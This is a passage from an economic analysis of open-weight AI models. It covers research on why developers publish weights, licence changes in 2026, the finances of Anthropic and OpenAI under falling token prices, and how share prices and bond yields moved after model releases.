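Data on earlier releases partly support this. For each 10 points (out of 100) by which a model beat the best existing open model on a common benchmark, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. The largest technology companies were about 20 percent more likely to publish than other businesses. These are correlations, and Habibi collected the data before DeepSeek's R1 appeared. Habibi's model explains Meta's early releases well, but it predicts that small companies with few products will keep their models closed, and by 2026 Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek were publishing theirs. It leaves out the attention these companies gained by publishing, from customers and investors who had not heard of them.

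Jamison and Yu estimate how much companies gain from openness now and how much they expect to gain later. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six points, such as its licence and training data, and counted how many developers built on it each month. Their theory is that openness attracts developers, whose feedback, data and methods help the company improve its next model. They assume that each company chooses the level of openness at which a little more would cost exactly what it brings in:

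cost of more openness = *φ* × (developers gained now) + *ν* × (gain through a better next model)

Here *φ* is the immediate value of what each developer gained, and *ν* is the value of future quality. Jamison and Yu find that immediate benefits cover less than half the cost of openness, and conclude that companies are investing in later models. Alibaba's Qwen was the only family with a statistically clear immediate return, as one would expect from a company that also sells cloud computing. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

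The reliability of the "less than half" figure depends on how the paper measured the cost. It first calculated the cost by assuming that *φ* was 2.5. Using that cost to estimate *φ* from the data then gave 0.03, about 80 times lower. The paper reports that repeating the process with the new value until the assumed and estimated values agreed was numerically unstable.

The method also assumes that companies expect future benefits to cover any cost that immediate benefits don't. A company that published a model to impress investors, to please its government or by misjudgment would look the same as one that expected a better next model. The study therefore gives some evidence that immediate use doesn't explain why companies release open models. It can't show that companies will get the returns they expect, and it leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai and competition from closed models.

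They also estimate that more openness is associated with more adoption for models that score below about 43 out of 100 on the Artificial Analysis index, and with less adoption for models above that. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models are too large for most people to run, so openness matters less to potential users. This pattern agrees with Habibi's finding that companies are less inclined to publish a model that is well ahead.

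Xu and colleagues use a two-period theoretical model to study openness and price together. A developer sets a fee for using its language model and decides how much to publish. Another company, such as the maker of a coding tool, adapts the language model for its customers. In the second period a rival developer appears, and the company can switch to the rival's model. Publishing more makes the first developer's model easier to adapt, but some of what the company learns from the published material also helps it adopt the rival's model. Experience with the first developer's model makes the company more likely to stay.

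The developer's best strategy depends on how strong this second effect is:

| How much experience ties the company to the model | Openness | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Full | High |
| More | Restricted | High |
| A great deal | Greater, but still partial | Low |

If experience ties the company to the developer only weakly, the developer expects to lose the company, so it publishes everything and earns what it can in the first period. If the ties are stronger, keeping the company is worthwhile, so the developer publishes less to make switching harder. If the ties are very strong, the developer charges a low fee to encourage the company to build up experience, and can then be more open.

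Some of the results concern government policy. A rule that requires full openness can make the rival so attractive that the developer stops trying to keep its customer and raises its fee. A subsidy for using the language model can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less. China's vouchers for model services resemble such a subsidy, but the effect depends on how strongly experience ties customers to the language model. In other cases, a small subsidy benefits everyone in the economic model except the government that pays for it.

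Xu and colleagues offer no data, and they assume the developer collects a fee for each use of its model. That assumption fits a closed API or K3's licence for large hosts better than a model that anyone can run without a fee. However, Moonshot's position resembles the first row of the table. Customers can switch between models easily, and Moonshot published K3 while charging near-frontier prices, then began selling its successor three months later.

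### Retreats and new entrants in 2026

In June 2026 Alderson warned that open weights were "quietly closing up". Meta had not published the weights of Muse Spark, and Alibaba was releasing more of its models first, or only, through its API. Moonshot's licence for K2.6, an earlier Kimi model, already required the largest products to display the model's name. France's Mistral also restricted some commercial uses. DeepSeek had instead made its terms more permissive.

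Some of these retreats were short. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in August, according to a headline beside LatePost's report. Meta returned to open releases in October with Muse Spark Open. New developers also joined, including Amazon with Ergo and Thinking Machines Lab with Inkling 2 Small. In March, Lambert had expected open-model developers to have less money to spend and only a few to survive. By December, more companies were publishing strong models, and investors had given the Chinese labs more money than ever.

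The licence changes have been more lasting. Moonshot asked large users of K2.6 for publicity. Three months later it asked large hosts of K3 for a separate agreement, which it is using to seek a share of their revenue. A business that buys from a small host may not notice the change. It mainly affects the large clouds, which can pass the cost on to their customers.

The share Moonshot can demand depends on the other free models. A host that refuses to pay can offer DeepSeek's models instead, so Moonshot can charge only for Kimi's advantage over them. If DeepSeek also began to charge hosts, or stopped publishing, Moonshot could ask for more.

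## Can the leading labs afford their lead if prices fall?

Free models limit what the leading labs can charge, and those labs spend much more than the developers of free models. If prices fell far enough, OpenAI and Anthropic might not be able to pay for their next frontier models. Their 2026 accounts suggest that Anthropic could withstand a good deal of this pressure, while OpenAI still depends on investors.

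### Anthropic is close to breaking even

Anthropic had to disclose its finances in autumn 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public. It added its results for July to September in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 2 November. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue for the quarter was about 240 times what DeepSeek earned in the first seven months of the year.

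Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's two main reasons. It spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge that grew because its convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) became more valuable.

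Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or 5 percent of the earlier quarter's sales. Higher usage added about $6 billion. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19 to 15 percent. If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, the margin would have been about 18 percent. The price cuts may therefore explain a good part of the fall, though Nolan attributes it largely to the expensive short-term computing. With a 15 percent margin, Anthropic could cut its average price by another 15 percent before its adjusted profit disappeared, if usage and costs stayed the same.

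The surplus on each sale is much larger than that. According to Downing, Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers. That is under $3 billion against revenue of $16.3 billion, or less than 19 cents of each dollar of revenue.

### $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so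 the next year's payments alone would use up all of it if sales stopped growing.

Anthropic has enough money to get through several bad years. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 956 million new shares at $83 each, a sale worth about $79 billion before costs. Together, these sums would cover spending of $70 billion a year for more than three years without any income from customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

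*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, while investors were paying 41 to 74 times revenue for Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Relative to sales, investors are therefore betting more on future growth at the developers of free models than at Anthropic.

The commitments are dangerous mainly because they stay fixed when prices fall. If the average token price halved and usage grew by only 50%, revenue would fall by 25%, but the $70 billion would still be due.

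In its filing, Anthropic also warned investors about competition, including the risk that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let rivals in less regulated places innovate and grow faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can speed up its own research. Anthropic doesn't seem to expect its present lead to protect it for long.

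### OpenAI still loses more than it earns

OpenAI is not yet publicly traded, so its financial figures come from documents journalists saw and from people who knew their contents. Dina (2026) collected several of these reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| | Anthropic, April to June | Anthropic, July to September | OpenAI, April to June | OpenAI, July to September |
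|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% | 18% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), so the full loss was about $13.5 billion. Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so OpenAI's reported revenue is smaller than it would be under Anthropic's rules.

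OpenAI's finances are improving, though slowly. In 2025 it spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, or about $2.60 for every dollar of sales (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $2.09 per dollar of sales, excluding share-based pay. Revenue grew 49 percent that quarter and costs grew 24 percent. If both rates held, OpenAI would almost break even in a year, at about $50 billion of revenue a quarter, after losing roughly another $29 billion.

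Both rates are unlikely to hold. In early December, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) described reports that sales growth had stalled. Investors may also be getting harder to persuade. Radar Digital, a minor outlet, reported in *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion so far. If that is right, even the full $20 billion would not cover the losses in the optimistic projection.

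### How quickly a lead has to pay for itself

Suppose a lab spends *r* a month on research and earns an extra *p* a month while its model is ahead of every free one. Each lead lasts *L* months, and the lab releases a new model every *T* months. If *L* is shorter than *T*, the lab is ahead for a fraction *L*/*T* of the time, and the lead pays for the research only if:

*p* × *L*/*T* ≥ *r*

If *L* is at least as long as *T*, the lab is always ahead and needs only *p* ≥ *r* to cover its research costs. Suppose those costs are $1 billion a month, roughly Anthropic's monthly spending on research computing in the first half of 2026, and the premium is an invented $1.5 billion a month. With a four-month lead, a lab that releases a model every four months earns the full $1.5 billion a month from being ahead. If it releases one every six months, it breaks even, and if it releases one every eight months,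 it earns $750 million a month, which doesn't cover its research.

A short lead therefore pushes a lab towards frequent releases. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and it was selling Fable 5.2 by early December. Taboga describes an even faster response, in which Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of Kimi K3's launch and overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. Some commentators suspect that American labs hold back finished models for such moments, but Taboga found no public evidence of this.

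Customers also don't all leave on the day a free model catches up. If the premium halves every two months after that, the lab that releases a model every eight months would earn an average of about $1.16 billion a month and cover its research after all. In *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note from before the filing, PitchBook similarly expects the company's benchmark leads to have a half-life of six to twelve months and switching costs to last longer. It estimates that Claude Code has 54 percent of the market for coding tools in large companies, which have built it into the systems that test and release their software.

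Anthropic's largest customers are a hard test of this argument. About 250 spent more than $10 million each in the year to September. If such a customer could cut its bill by 70 percent with $150,000 of engineering work, the work would pay for itself in about eight days. Yet Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Some may also use free models, but they have not been leaving in large numbers.

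OpenAI is trying to sell more than access to its models. Its business with companies doubled in the third quarter and brought in more than half its revenue, according to its president, Greg Brockman, cited by 金融界. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August these were bringing in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 2 percent of the $50 billion annualised revenue OpenAI gave investors for September. Brockman has also made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main goal, as Constantin reports. This measure values money earned sooner more than money earned later, which makes sense for a company whose best model may have equals within months.

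### Stranded machines or busier ones?

Dean Ball objected that free models shorten the period in which a lab can earn back its investment. The opposite view is that cheaper tokens increase usage so much that closed labs and free models can both grow.

Each view implies a different amount of extra usage from a price cut. Suppose a lab charges $10 for a million tokens that cost $2 to serve. If it halves the price while better software cuts the serving cost by 30 percent, to $1.40, the surplus falls from $8 to $3.60. The lab would then have to sell 2.2 times as many tokens to earn the same total surplus, which would take 56 percent more machine time even with the better software. If it had to rent those machines at short notice, as Anthropic did, it would lose part of the gain.

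Anthropic's usage, measured at the old prices, grew by about 52 percent in the third quarter. At that pace, sales would take nearly six months to grow 2.2-fold. Free models were about three months behind in early December. A lab that halved its prices could therefore face a matching free model before it had recovered the lost income. Faster growth in usage would change this result, and the 2026 price cuts were too recent for anyone to measure their full effect.

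So far, though, usage has grown enormously, even for the closed models whose share of OpenRouter's traffic fell. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Taboga treats this as an example of the Jevons paradox, but Nvidia's sales also include chips that companies bought in the hope of future demand, and many of those companies could lose money if it doesn't come.

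The labs would not bear all of those losses. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on capital equipment, so other companies must own most of the machines it uses. If OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, those companies would have to find new customers for the machines. Companies that host free models would be obvious candidates, so a collapse in the labs' spending could make free models cheaper to run.

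The leading labs also face problems other than free models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground mainly to another closed lab, OpenAI. He attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, a lukewarm reception for several Opus models and the data-retention terms for Fable. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

### Why Google is in a different position

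Google can pay for research out of profits from search advertising and other businesses, so its models don't have to earn back their own cost within a few months. It also uses these models to improve products that people already use. Lower token prices reduce what Google earns from selling access to Gemini, but they also reduce the cost of putting AI into search.

Google also earns money from its competitors. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, more than an eighth of all Anthropic's spending commitments, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns part of Anthropic. If free models led companies to use more AI, some would rent Google's machines to run those models. Specialist labs have fewer ways to benefit from a rival's success.

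Google's profits may not cover the building it plans, however. In June 2026 it announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But it can raise that money on the strength of its whole business, whereas investors in OpenAI have to believe in OpenAI's models.

### How share prices moved after R1 and K3

Share prices offer some evidence of which companies investors think free models will hurt. Taboga compared changes in share prices around the releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

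| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| OpenAI (futures) | | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | | −1.8% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | | −17.1% |

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In Taboga's view, R1 changed investors' expectations about costs. Nvidia's shares fell because companies might buy fewer chips if a strong model needed so little computing. K3 cost nearly as much to use as the leading closed models, so it did not raise that concern. Investors instead saw one more credible supplier at that price, which was worst for companies that sold much the same thing and had little else to sell.

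Z.ai and MiniMax fit that description. Before K3, Z.ai had the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, and MiniMax had the only open one that accepted images and video directly. Both publish their weights, so the companies that lost most from a new free model were makers of other free models. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open-weight models, but their shares hardly moved. Taboga attributes this to their other businesses. He concludes that free models move profits between parts of the AI industry without eliminating those profits.

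He describes the falls without claiming that the models caused them. Companies were reporting their earnings during both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip makers, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Such news could have deepened the falls or hidden part of them, so the models' effect may have been smaller or larger than the falls. The choice of dates also matters, because R1 came out on 20 January but prices moved mainly from the 24th, after people had begun using and analysing it. The prices for OpenAI and Anthropic are even weaker evidence, because they come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may have been thin.

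Alphabet's fall is also some evidence against the idea that a broad business gives protection. Its shares fell more than Anthropic's futures, though far less than Z.ai's shares. Investors may have been worried about Google's models, chips or something else.

### Bond yields after open and closed releases

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) is a wider study, covering 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed. It looks at yields on US government bonds, the annual return investors get for lending. In economic theory, yields should rise if people expect to be much richer, or expect a catastrophe, because either belief gives them less reason to save.

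Björkegren added up the daily changes in yields from 15 business days before each release to 15 days after it, adjusting for overlapping periods and the general trend. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across both groups, the average effect was close to zero.

The gap between the groups mostly held when he left out some of the releases, changed the length of the period, controlled for other news and compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates. In several of these checks, though, he could not clearly separate the rise after open releases from the trend. The model's score, its distance from the frontier and, among open models, whether a Chinese lab had made it did not explain the pattern.

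The results have several possible explanations. Open models let more companies invest in AI, and those companies may borrow more, which would push yields up. Investors may expect faster growth or greater danger from open models. The release dates may also coincide with other events that moved yields. Björkegren can't tell which explanation is right. His sample also leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax.

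Even if open releases raised yields, the effect on the labs would be small. An extra 15 basis points on $100 billion of borrowing costs $150 million a year, about 0.2 percent of what Anthropic has to pay for its commitments over the next twelve months. Share prices would be more informative about the labs' profits, but the share price results were too noisy to be useful. In 2023 and 2024, shares in large American technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When Björkegren included 2025, the difference disappeared for the S&P 500 and turned slightly positive for Google and Amazon.
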